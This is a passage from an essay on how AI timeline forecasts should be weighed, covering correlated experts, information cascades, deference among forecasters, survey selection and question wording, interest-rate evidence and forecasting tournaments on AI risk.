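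Recruiting more people from the same group achieves little, because an extra correlated expert usually adds very little information (Morrison and Schmittlein, 1991, *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have*). At a correlation of 0.5, the eleventh forecaster adds about as much as 0.015 of an independent forecaster. LEAP's 339 experts would be worth 4.9 independent forecasters at a correlation of 0.2, and a random twenty of them would be worth 4.2. Nobody knows the true correlation for AGI dates, because nobody can calculate the errors until AGI arrives. A large panel is still useful, especially for finding out how widely opinions vary.

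A second opinion is much more informative when it comes from someone who makes different mistakes. In *The Epistemology of Disagreement*, Mulligan describes three professional gamblers who pick winning horses equally often. Two of them judge by how the horses look on the morning of the race, and the third uses a mathematical system based on historical data. The two who share a method tend to win and lose together, so each learns more from the third gambler's opinion than from the other's agreement.

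Suppose 99 forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, and one outsider is equally accurate but has errors unrelated to theirs. Together, the 99 provide about as much evidence as two independent forecasters, so the best weighted average gives the outsider about a third of the weight. A simple average would give her 1%. The larger weight is right only if she is about as accurate as the others, which a listener may find harder to judge than whether she is different.

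### An information cascade, step by step

Even people who defer sensibly can produce a consensus that contains hardly any evidence. The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, and separately Abhijit Banerjee, showed this in 1992 with models in which people choose in turn and can see earlier choices.

Suppose forecasters take turns saying whether AGI will arrive "early" or "late", and all start out thinking the two equally likely. Each has one private clue that is right two-thirds of the time, so it doubles or halves the odds of "early". Each announces whichever answer then seems more likely, following their own clue if there is a tie.

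1. The first forecaster's clue points to early AGI. Her odds are 2 to 1, and she says "early".
2. The second forecaster's clue also points to early AGI. His odds are 4 to 1, and he says "early". With the opposite clue, his odds would have been even and he would have said "late", so everyone can tell which clue he had.
3. The third forecaster's clue points to late AGI. It cuts the odds from 4 to 1 to 2 to 1, so she still says "early".
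4. The fourth forecaster knows that the third would have said "early" with either clue, so he learns nothing from her. He is in the same position that she was in, and he says "early" too.

Everyone after him does the same. A visitor who hears twenty people say "early" and treats them as independent will calculate odds of a million to one. The announcements justify odds of only 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%, and all eighteen later forecasters might have had clues that pointed the other way. In this model, the group settles on the wrong answer one time in five. If 101 people had instead voted according to their private clues, the majority would have been wrong less than one time in a thousand.

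Such a consensus is fragile. Suppose everyone knows that the twenty-first forecaster has stronger evidence than the rest, enough to change the odds by a factor of five, and she says "late". The odds fall to 4 to 5, and the next forecaster follows his own clue again. A community that has agreed for years could therefore split after one fairly modest piece of news.

This cascade continues because forecasters give one-word answers. If the third forecaster had stated a probability, she would have said 67% with a late clue and 89% with an early one, and everyone after her could have worked out which clue she had. This is a good reason to ask people for probabilities instead of whether they have "short timelines". But readers can recover a forecaster's own evidence from her probability only if they know whose opinions she had taken into account.

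### When forecasts travel in a circle

Forecasters also read one another repeatedly, so a person's own evidence can come back to them through other people's forecasts. Suppose Alma reads Bruno's forecasts, Bruno reads Clara's and Clara reads Alma's. All three start with a 20% chance of AGI by 2035. Clara then sees evidence that doubles her odds, taking her to 33%, while the other two see nothing new. Every month, each of them calculates the Bayes factor that would have moved the person they read from 20% to that person's latest forecast, then multiplies their own odds by it as if it were new evidence.

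| | Start | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alma, who reads Bruno | 20% | 20% | 33% | 67% |
| Bruno, who reads Clara | 20% | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| Clara, who reads Alma | 33% | 33% | 33% | 50% |

Only Clara has ever had any evidence of her own, so all three should forecast 33%. Bruno makes the first mistake in month 2, when he counts Clara's evidence again after already using it in month 1. In month 3, Clara gets her own evidence back from Alma, who got it from Bruno, and mistakes it for confirmation. In month 4, all three forecasts are 89% or higher.

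Averaging would keep the forecasts from escalating. If each person instead moved halfway each month toward the forecast they read, all three would settle at about 24%. That is too low, because it dilutes Clara's evidence with the opinions of two people who had no evidence. An outsider surveying them would again find complete agreement.

In 2011 Jan Lorenz and colleagues published an experiment on what happens when people see each other's estimates. They had 144 participants answer factual questions with numerical answers, repeating each question five times. Between rounds, some participants saw the average of the others' answers, some saw every answer, and a control group saw none. The groups were fairly accurate at first. Seeing other people's answers brought the estimates closer together without reducing the group's collective error, and the truth tended to end up nearer the edge of the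 range. The participants also became more confident, though they were no more accurate.

Lorenz's experiment shows that people can converge and grow more confident without learning anything, so the spread of a group's forecasts can be a misleading guide to how wrong the group might be. But the participants exchanged only numbers, while AI forecasters also exchange arguments and data, which can correct mistakes. The experiment therefore doesn't show that discussion makes AI timelines worse.

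### Who defers to whom on AI timelines

In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to*, Clarke (2022) wrote that few of the people who quoted an AI timeline seemed to have worked one out themselves, and few said where theirs came from. Clarke worried that everyone was treating everyone else's views as independent impressions when all the knowledge came from "the same (e.g.) ten people".

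One reader replied that in 2018 more than a dozen people had told him some AI milestone was imminent, all saying they had heard it from smart people they trusted. He spoke to a couple of those sources, who had heard it from other smart people and from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. So the dozen opinions may have been little more evidence than one. The reader no longer remembered what the milestone was, but he recalled that it did arrive about a year later.

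Clarke also surveyed people on whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on AI timelines. The survey got responses in October 2022 from 91 users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, discussion sites where many people worry about advanced AI. The most common answers were the respondents themselves and Ajeya Cotra.

The survey is only weak evidence about the wider community. Clarke advertised it in a post about deference and anyone could answer, so the respondents selected themselves. They may also have exaggerated their independence, because people don't like to admit, even anonymously, that they have no view of their own. One reader who might have claimed an independent view said afterwards that it had been a mixture of confusion, intuition and beliefs picked up from the people around them. Cotra's dates of 2040 or 2050 and Kokotajlo's estimate of five to seven years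 had influenced this reader even where they thought they had their own opinion. Clarke asked only for names, so we can't tell from the answers who had examined Cotra's reasoning and who had copied her date.

The survey is also four years old, and some of the people it named have since started deferring to others. Cotra and Kokotajlo now give weight to Greenblatt's views, so anyone who still treats them as separate authorities is partly counting his views twice.

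### Three methods with one person's numbers

Kokotajlo's deference is unusually easy to measure because Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead published the inputs to their forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Their favourite method starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. The simplest version assumes that the uplift minus one keeps doubling at a constant rate, and calculates when the uplift will be high enough for an Automated Coder.

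Kokotajlo put today's uplift at 2 and the required uplift at 20. The quantity that doubles is uplift minus 1, so it must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings. At the doubling time of three and a half months suggested by Anthropic's staff surveys, that would take 15 months from August 2026, until November 2027. At the five months he chose, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, it takes 21 months, until May 2028. The longer doubling time therefore delayed the simple version of his forecast by about half a year. Kokotajlo also used Greenblatt's private estimate of how much AI was speeding up research work when he set today's uplift.

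The group's other two methods extrapolate the length of tasks AI can complete and the revenue of AI companies. All three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo had guessed the inputs without working out the results in his head, so he was struck that the methods had agreed "independently", and he became slightly more confident.

The agreement is some evidence, because the data come from staff surveys, test results and company revenue, and if one of those had been badly misleading, the methods might well have disagreed. But for each method, Kokotajlo had to guess what level would correspond to an Automated Coder. Someone who already expects one in 2028 could easily guess too low all three times. The AI Futures Project concedes in a footnote that its members may have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing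 inputs, but Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's output before he set his. All the methods also extrapolate recent growth, so their forecasts would all be too early if investment in AI collapsed.

Goldman's test also applies to methods. If an Automated Coder were ten years away, would these three methods still have agreed on roughly 2028? They quite possibly would, because the same person chose the inputs and all three rely on recent trends continuing. If their errors had a correlation of 0.7, the three methods would be equivalent to 1.25 independent ones, and combining them should narrow Kokotajlo's interval by about 10%, compared with 42% for three independent methods. His slight gain in confidence therefore seems about right, although "independently" was too strong.

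Halstead moved the other way, cutting the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60% because he thought it was overconfident. A better test of the methods would be to give each one to a different person and have them choose their inputs before talking to one another.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam makes the related complaint that well-known charts predicting a fast takeoff often use the same METR data and METR's idea of measuring AI by the length of the tasks it can do. Several such charts that point to the same year may therefore provide little more evidence than one.

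### One report in November 2026

According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), METR's report on Anthropic was the most influential new evidence behind the alarm of November 2026. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, which redacted the most important evidence before publication. The magazine also describes the people who worry about AI risks as a small world. Cotra, who works at METR, is married to Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member, and both gave some of the starkest warnings that month.

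In August, even Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance to a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. After METR's report, Lifland and colleagues all expected one in 2027. A dozen prominent forecasters shortened their timelines within two weeks, but these weren't a dozen separate pieces of evidence, because most of the forecasters were reacting to the same report. They couldn't see the redacted data, so they would probably have reacted similarly if METR had misread it. Their agreement about how fast Anthropic is moving therefore adds little to the evidence from METR's report. They could reason independently about what would follow from that speed, and they disagreed about it.

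Mowshowitz changed his views only slightly in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) because he had already made the large changes. He pointed out that six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its documentation for Opus 5.5. In *Quickly, There’s No Time* he wrote that many of the new forecasts looked like corrections for a failure to update earlier.

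If he is right, many forecasters had been making the same mistake, and deference may have helped to spread it. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR estimated about 2, but wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3. When Kokotajlo deferred to Greenblatt and Lifland in August, he too moved toward slower progress. He was estimating a different quantity, and a single case can't establish much, but it shows how several forecasters can adopt one respected person's caution and then all have to correct their forecasts at the same time.

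### Publishing independent impressions

Clarke's remedy was for people to name the person or method behind their date. Someone might explain that they had spent half an hour putting their own numbers into Cotra's biological anchors model and hadn't examined its assumptions. A more demanding version would have forecasters publish their independent impression separately from their all-things-considered view. A reader following a single forecaster needs the all-things-considered view, since it uses the most information, but one pooling many forecasts should prefer the independent impressions, so that nobody's opinion is counted several times.

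Having forecasters report separately could add more evidence than recruiting more of them. Twenty forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 provide as much evidence as 1.6 independent ones. If separate reporting halved the correlation, they would provide as much as 3, whereas adding eighty equally correlated forecasters would raise the total only to 1.7. In *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, Jacobs (1995) similarly calls for training that makes experts relatively independent, or for pooling methods that account for their dependence.

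Independent impressions still aren't fully independent. As Clarke's readers used the term, a person's independent impression may include other people's arguments if they find them convincing, so forecasters who have read the same essays will still make some of the same mistakes. One commenter on Clarke's post doubted that people can tell arguments from testimony, and added that beliefs based on the two tend to blend over time. Someone who hears that AI is a certain number of years away for certain technical reasons may think the reasons persuaded them, when they really just trusted the speaker. The arguments people hear are also filtered, because enthusiasts don't always repeat the objections. Writing down a forecast before reading anyone else's would probably work better than trying to subtract their influence afterwards.

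Another commenter warned about "anti-deference", which means moving away from someone's view because of who holds it. If Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of deep learning, says that current methods can't lead to AGI, people who distrust him might shorten their timelines. Barnett observes that someone who automatically reverses another person's answers depends on that person as much as someone who copies them, though it may feel like thinking for oneself.

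### Agreement that comes from good evidence

It would be just as wrong to dismiss a community's forecasts because its members know each other and read the same things. People who are usually right will usually agree. Barnett calculates that two people who each answer correctly five times in six must give the same answer at least two-thirds of the time, even if they have never met. Agreement alone therefore isn't a sign of copying. Shared errors are better evidence of it, so the r in the formula is the correlation between people's errors, not between their forecasts.

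Shared evidence can also be very good evidence. The millions who judge a chicken by its strut count as one independent judge, but their shared judgment is right 90% of the time. The effective number of forecasters measures how much a group's members repeat each other, not how accurate they are. If ten independent forecasters are each typically off by 15 years, their average is typically off by nearly five. A hundred forecasters who are each typically off by three years, with errors correlated at 0.8, count as only 1.25 independent forecasters, yet their average is typically off by less than three years.

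Goldman accepts that a novice may often presume some independence among scientists, because they criticise one another's work. But the novice shouldn't simply count how many experts hold each view. A small group whose members are reliable and reason separately can outweigh a larger one, and Goldman wouldn't favour creationists over evolutionary scientists even if the creationists were more numerous. Members of the AI Futures Project publish different inputs, adjust the model's output in different directions and invite corrections, so they are very unlike a guru and his followers.

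Sceptics also share their sources. Economists who expect AGI to arrive late because of the history of economic growth all use the same few centuries of data, so a hundred of them may provide only as much evidence as a handful of independent forecasters. A listener who has already heard many people from one camp will usually learn more from one well-informed member of the other camp than from hearing twice as many people from the first.

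## How do the choice of experts and the wording of questions shape the consensus?

The date experts give for human-level AI depends heavily on who chose the experts and who wrote the question. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22% of them thought AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years. A month earlier, AI Impacts had published the newest edition of ESPAI, in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042. A journalist could defensibly report that AI researchers expect human-level AI by 2031, since 65% of the Cybernews respondents chose five years or less, or by 2042, using ESPAI.

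With 103 respondents, chance could move the 22% by about eight points either way, far too little to explain the difference. The definitions explain some of it. Cybernews asked about AI that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-educated person, whereas HLMI has to beat people at every task and cost less. The ESPAI respondents also answered in December 2024, before nearly two years of rapid progress.

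### Who ends up in the sample

AI Impacts invites everyone it can find who published in a given year at six leading AI conferences and journals, rather than choosing experts by reputation. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the latest invitation went to 19,874 addresses and brought 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of these replies after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

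Even this list misses an important group. The leading AI companies publish less and less at those six venues, so their researchers are probably underrepresented. That matters because company staff tend to expect faster progress. In August 2026, Anthropic polled 1,334 of its staff while the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, report that 91% of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. (NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* adds that the public figure had reached 44% by September.)

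Selection alone could produce a gap that large. The odds of expecting a Nobel-level discovery are 39 to 61 among the public and 91 to 9 among the staff, so people who expect one would have to be about 16 times as likely as others to end up at Anthropic. But Anthropic doesn't hire from the general public, and if 70% of the people it might hire already expect such a discovery, they would only have to be about four times as likely as the rest to end up there.

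The staff also know things that the public doesn't, because they work with frontier AI every day. Among staff, 59% say it cuts the time a suitable task takes to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. But the staff also have a financial interest in believing that their company will succeed. A reader should learn from their experience and discount the influence of that interest, but the poll can't separate the two. Knowing what the staff expected before they joined would help.

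### Beliefs that choose a career

Selection is probably strongest in AI safety. Mother Jones observes that the term "AI safety" now belongs almost entirely to a circle of nonprofits whose main fear is existential risk from AI. Someone who is convinced that AGI will arrive by 2030 has more reason to give up another career to prepare for it than someone who expects it in 2080. A survey of these organisations' leaders will therefore find short timelines partly because people joined after coming to expect AGI soon. Sarma and colleagues warn of a milder version among AI researchers in general, since people who are optimistic about a field's potential are more likely to enter it.

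Suppose 40% of technically trained people would expect AGI by 2035 if it were coming by then, and 20% would if it weren't. Suppose also that those who expect it are ten times as likely as the others to work in AI safety. The table shows what probability Nadia, who starts at 30%, should give to AGI by 2035 after asking one person.

| Whom Nadia asks | Says "by 2035" if it's coming | Says "by 2035" if it isn't | Nadia after "by 2035" | Nadia after "later" |
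|---|---|---|---|---|
| A technically trained person at random | 40% | 20% | 46% | 24% |
| An AI safety worker at random | 87% | 71% | 34% | 16% |

The safety worker's short timeline hardly moves her, because most people in that job would have one either way. A safety worker who expects AGI later should move her a lot. (She should check that he didn't join for some other reason, such as a worry about present-day AI.)

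If Nadia knew that technically trained people who expect AGI by 2035 were ten times as likely to join the field as those who don't, she could correct a poll for this. If a poll of the whole field found 87% expecting AGI by 2035, she could infer that 40% of technically trained people expect it. But the poll would also find 87% if only 20% of them expected it and they were 27 times as likely to join. Nobody has measured this factor for AI safety, and polling more safety workers wouldn't reveal it.

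People also select themselves by deciding whether to answer. *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) presented the previous edition of ESPAI, which had a response rate of 15%. A reader objected that researchers who weren't worried about AI had probably ignored the invitation. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that respondents received $50, and that 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. About one respondent in ten had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median risk of human extinction or a similar disaster as everyone else, 5%.

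This is a good defence against the charge that worried people dominated the survey, though it mostly concerns estimates of risk, not dates. The known bias in who responded makes the survey's dates later. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average person on the list. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) found that those who did respond expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the other respondents.

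### What company leaders say

Heads of AI companies are even more heavily selected, since hardly anyone would run a company that is trying to build AGI if they expected it to take until 2100. According to ABC Money's *The AGI Timeline* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic forecasts AGI by 2026 or 2027, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind forecasts it in three to five years. In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, hinted that its new Astra model might begin the AGI era, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article.

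Leaders of AI companies may exaggerate how soon advanced AI will arrive, because a near date attracts investors and recruits and makes the company sound important to governments. *How fast is AI going to develop?*, an investment commentary, raises a similar suspicion about AI specialists in general, whose forecasts of AI's economic benefits were higher than other people's. It calls this "talking your own book", a trader's phrase for praising what one already owns.

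But leaders also have reasons to sound calmer than they are. A forecast of superhuman AI within two years could alarm the public, invite regulation and make customers wonder what the company is doing. Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 after three years of training models at OpenAI and Anthropic. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes his claim that executives choose their words to sound sensible in the press while "the same people express fear privately". His account fits these incentives, though it comes from one person explaining why he had quit.

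Both pressures make a leader's public statements depend less on what he believes, which makes the statements weaker evidence. The pressures can't be assumed to cancel and leave an honest forecast. Opinions given with less at stake are more useful. The Anthropic poll is modest evidence that Amodei isn't inventing his optimism for investors, because most of the staff seem to share it. But the poll doesn't show that they are right, and Anthropic published it itself.

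### What interest rates imply

In 2023, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish tried to infer the beliefs of the investors who set long-term interest rates, a group not selected for its interest in AI. They argued that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates should be high if investors expect transformative AI soon. People who expect to be far richer in ten years have little reason to save for then, and people who expect to be dead by then have no reason to. Both groups would save less and borrow more today, which would push rates up.

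A simplified calculation shows the size of the effect. Suppose an investor thinks that a dollar will be worth almost nothing to her in T years if AI has transformed the world by then, for better or worse, and puts the chance of this at p. To lend for T years, she will want an extra yearly return of about:

−ln(1 − p) ÷ T

A 50% chance within ten years adds about 7 percentage points a year. Long-term real rates in the United States were below 2% in early 2023, so Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that investors weren't expecting transformative AI, aligned or not, within the next few decades. They said believers in short timelines could either accept that the market might be right or bet against it, for instance by borrowing at those low rates.

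The same formula shows that rates are weak evidence about longer timelines. A 20% chance within 13 years, which is roughly what LEAP's median expert gives for AGI by 2039, adds only 1.7 percentage points to rates. An ageing population or a change in government borrowing could easily hide an effect of that size. So the low rates of 2023 were decent evidence that investors didn't share Kokotajlo's timelines, but we can't tell from them whether investors shared LEAP's view or believed AGI would never come.

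Critics replied that investors may not have thought about AGI, and that the few who had couldn't move such a large market. Those few would also have had to hold their bets for years, and couldn't have collected if AI killed everyone. The direction of the effect is also uncertain, because workers who expect AI to take their wages and make other people rich may save more, which would push interest rates down.

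Later evidence complicates the argument further. In 2025, Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined US bond yields around the major AI model releases of 2023 and 2024, and found that long-term yields typically fell. In a standard model, this means that investors had lowered their expectations of growth or had come to see extreme outcomes, good or bad, as less likely. It seems odd that impressive new models would have that effect. Perhaps investors had hoped for more, or perhaps beliefs about AI don't affect rates as they would have to for the 2023 argument to hold. Interest rates are still a useful source, since bond investors probably make different mistakes from AI researchers, but a forecaster shouldn't change a forecast much because of them.

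### Tasks and occupations, years and probabilities

The choice of group sometimes has only a small effect on the average forecast. Ezra Karger and colleagues asked economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and members of the public about the same three scenarios for AI progress by 2030. On average, the groups gave fairly similar answers, with AI specialists and the public leaning slightly toward rapid progress and superforecasters toward slow progress. People within each group disagreed far more than the groups differed from each other. Some of the differences between published surveys must therefore come from their questions.

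ESPAI provides the best evidence that wording affects forecasts, because AI Impacts asks similar questions in different ways and assigns respondents to them at random. Some respondents forecast when AI will be able to do all tasks, and others when it will be able to do all occupations. The 2047 forecast that many papers still quote is out of date, but the gap between answers to the two questions has appeared in every edition.

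| Survey | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Eight years of AI progress, including the arrival of ChatGPT, brought the date for tasks forward by 19 years. In the latest edition, asking about occupations instead of tasks moves it back by 56. (Analysts can move it again by choosing another pooling rule, as Adamczewski showed.)

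AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large. Both questions tell respondents to consider what is feasible, not what society will adopt, and to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. But only the task question asks them to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the occupation question, respondents also have to forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and name a job they think will be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a surgeon's manual work may well make full automation seem further away. In 2023, the last jobs respondents most often named were in computing and mathematics, their own kind of work.

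A smaller change in wording also has a large effect. AI Impacts asks half of its respondents for the years by which HLMI will have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. It asks the other half for the chance that HLMI will arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years. In 2023, people who gave years put the 50% point 17 years away, and people who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. AI Impacts assigned them at random, so the two halves should have held much the same beliefs. It doesn't know which wording gives better forecasts, and it combines the two sets of answers with equal weight.

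The later journal version of the paper, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a third way of estimating the date. Respondents estimated what fraction of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. Extending that rate gave a median of 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for all tasks than to the 93 years for all occupations. This gives some reason to trust the task question more, although respondents were again judging their own field and the calculation ignored any acceleration.

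Estimates of risk can be even more sensitive to wording. In a related study of the existential risk from AI, college graduates gave estimates almost a million times lower when the question included examples of very unlikely events. In a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in an open-ended question, whereas 51% of ESPAI's latest respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a comparable outcome. These two results give very different impressions of researchers' concern, but Portfolio notes that they don't contradict each other, because people can take a risk seriously while worrying more about something else.

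### Bias and noise

A forecaster who knows how far a sample leans toward early dates can move its estimate later by that amount before using it. Framing effects show that answers depend partly on how a question is worded, so the forecaster should instead update less on those answers, whether they are earlier or later than the forecaster's own estimate. Asking the question in several ways helps, but interviewing more people doesn't, because everyone who reads the same wording is subject to the same influence.

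Suppose Nadia's median for HLMI was 40 years away in December 2024. Her distribution is log-normal with a standard deviation of 1, as in the earlier example of two forecasters' curves. She thinks the researchers' collective judgement is typically off by a factor of about 1.6, which is a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale. If she reads only their answer for tasks, 18 years, and takes it at face value, her median drops to 21 years.

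Then she learns that the answer for occupations was 74 years. One answer is half of 36 years and the other is double, so she decides that the wording typically adds an error of about a factor of two. If she had known this from the start, the task answer alone would have moved her estimate to 25 years. Using both answers puts her estimate at 38 years, almost where it began. This calculation assumes that the two questions measure the same thing equally well. If she thinks the occupation question misled people, her estimate should be between 25 and 38 years.

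### The LEAP scenario question

Wording can also mislead the people who report a survey. LEAP's first wave described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. Panelists forecast what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. Murphy and colleagues originally presented these forecasts as the probabilities of the three scenarios.

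But the answers were forecasts of a vote share, which isn't a probability. One panelist might be sure that opinion in 2030 will be divided, with 30% of the panel choosing "rapid". Another might see a 30% chance that AI will have changed the world so obviously that everybody chooses "rapid", and a 70% chance that nobody does. Both could answer 30%, even though the first sees no chance of a majority for "rapid" and the second sees a 30% chance. The second could also answer zero, since that is the most likely vote share.

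After readers pointed this out, the Forecasting Research Institute changed the wording by early December 2025. A comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement, quotes the new version, which says the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say that the rapid scenario fits best. The figures quoted earlier as chances, 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress, are therefore the shares of panelists that the average expert expects to pick each scenario. They don't show that the typical expert gives the company leaders' view almost a one-in-four chance of being right.

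Critics also complained that the slow scenario wasn't very slow. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher. Panelists who expected less had no lower option. One of the report's authors replied that "best match" covers slower worlds too, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true. He also defended asking about a vote, because it lets the organisers reward accuracy on a question that has no objective answer. LEAP's 2026 question about AGI keeps this advantage without the ambiguity, because panelists give the probability of a majority instead of a vote share.

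### Why ask AI researchers at all?

Grace and colleagues accept most of this criticism. Their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting, specialists in many fields have forecast badly, and answers that vary this much with wording can't be an accurate guide. Respondents don't even seem to know how much they disagree. Their dates for HLMI varied widely, but only 10% thought their views differed a lot from those of the typical AI researcher.

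Their defence is that AI researchers know the technology and have watched it develop, so they are among the people best placed to make an educated guess. An average of many noisy guesses can also be fairly accurate. AI Impacts adds that governments can't avoid guessing, because any decision to speed up or regulate a technology relies on a guess about its future. The guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guess of the official who has to decide.

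The argument is a convincing reason to run the survey, but it gives little support to any particular date. Changes in the researchers' answers show their knowledge more clearly, because AI Impacts has kept its main questions almost identical and a constant bias in the wording can't produce a trend. Between 2022 and 2024, the date for all tasks moved 18 years earlier and the date for all occupations moved 66 years earlier. The sample changed from two publication venues to six, but in 2023 the researchers from the original two gave much the same answers as the rest. We can therefore be much more confident that AI researchers came to expect faster progress than that they expect HLMI in 2042.

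## Do forecasters revise their timelines as Bayes' rule requires?

Between 2022 and 2024, AI researchers came to expect faster progress. How much a reader should learn from that shift depends on how well the researchers revise their beliefs. If they overreact to every impressive new model, their earlier dates are weaker evidence than they look, but if they cling to old opinions, even a small shift may be strong evidence. Studies of forecasters have found both overreaction and underreaction, and they also show that forecasters seldom move toward one another's views.

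### Four months of argument

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 89 experts and 80 superforecasters spent four months forecasting threats to humanity, including AI. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the timeline forecasts with the institute, describes a four-stage process in which participants worked in teams and each team summarised its members' main arguments. Because a prize for correctly predicting extinction could never be collected, most of the money was for persuading others, forecasting events that would precede a catastrophe, or predicting what other participants would say, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains.

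The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. The two groups also finished far apart on AI timelines. One question was when a single AI system would pass four tests, including interview-level programming problems and a two-hour Turing test with judges trying to expose it. Another was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say that AGI existed.

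| Median forecast at the end of the XPT | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI passes the four tests | 2060 | 2046 |
| Bostrom says AGI exists by 2030 | 1% | 3% |
| Bostrom says AGI exists by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% |
| Bostrom says AGI exists by 2100 | 75% | 85% |

These are final forecasts, so they show the gap that remained after the discussion but not how much the discussion had narrowed it. The samples are also small. About 33 superforecasters and 24 experts gave dates for the four tests, and at most 15 experts answered the question about Bostrom.

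Some participants did give weight to outside opinion. One team wrote in its summary that Cotra, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the Metaculus community had studied the subject closely, and that "it may be wise to defer somewhat" to them. Metaculus's date for AGI had moved 15 years earlier in recent months, according to another passage. Deferring to a published forecast may be easier than deferring to a stranger on one's own team who is arguing back.

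Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, write that the lack of persuasion would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesians patiently weighing clues about the distant future, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially on questions where they will never be proved embarrassingly wrong. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. These people also overestimated how worried others were.

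Participants gave more ordinary reasons. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was unusually worried about AI, thought the discussion was spread too thinly over 59 questions. The organisers wanted each person to focus on at least 15 of them. His main success was in persuading a participant who doubted that AI could ever understand causality. McCluskey pointed him to Judea Pearl's work, which made the problem seem more solvable to him. Others complained of slow replies, hasty notes and teammates they knew little about beyond a username. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

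Poor discussion explains why participants didn't absorb one another's arguments, but it only partly excuses them. Other people's forecasts are evidence too, and participants could see that a group of capable people disagreed with them by a wide margin. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on questions that had resolved by mid-2025, though nobody could have known that in 2022.

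Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, tried to update on the result as an outsider. He had put the chance of human extinction from AI at 33%, far above the medians of both groups. After some struggle he moved to between 20% and 25%, dividing his odds by 1.5 to 2. He would have moved further if he hadn't read McCluskey's account, because the sceptics' arguments in it struck him as poor. Giving a forecast less weight for this reason can be legitimate Bayesian reasoning, since bad arguments are evidence that a forecast is unreliable, but it is easy to abuse because other people's arguments nearly always look worse than one's own.

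### Eight weeks on one question

The institute then tried a smaller, more intensive format. In April and May 2023, it had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who weren't discuss one question, whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The worried participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on background reading, online discussion and video calls, and the median worried participant spent 31.

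In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said they hadn't changed their forecasts because of the arguments they heard. Some movement toward the middle would be likely even without discussion, because the institute chose people who strongly disagreed, and people with extreme answers often give milder ones when asked again.

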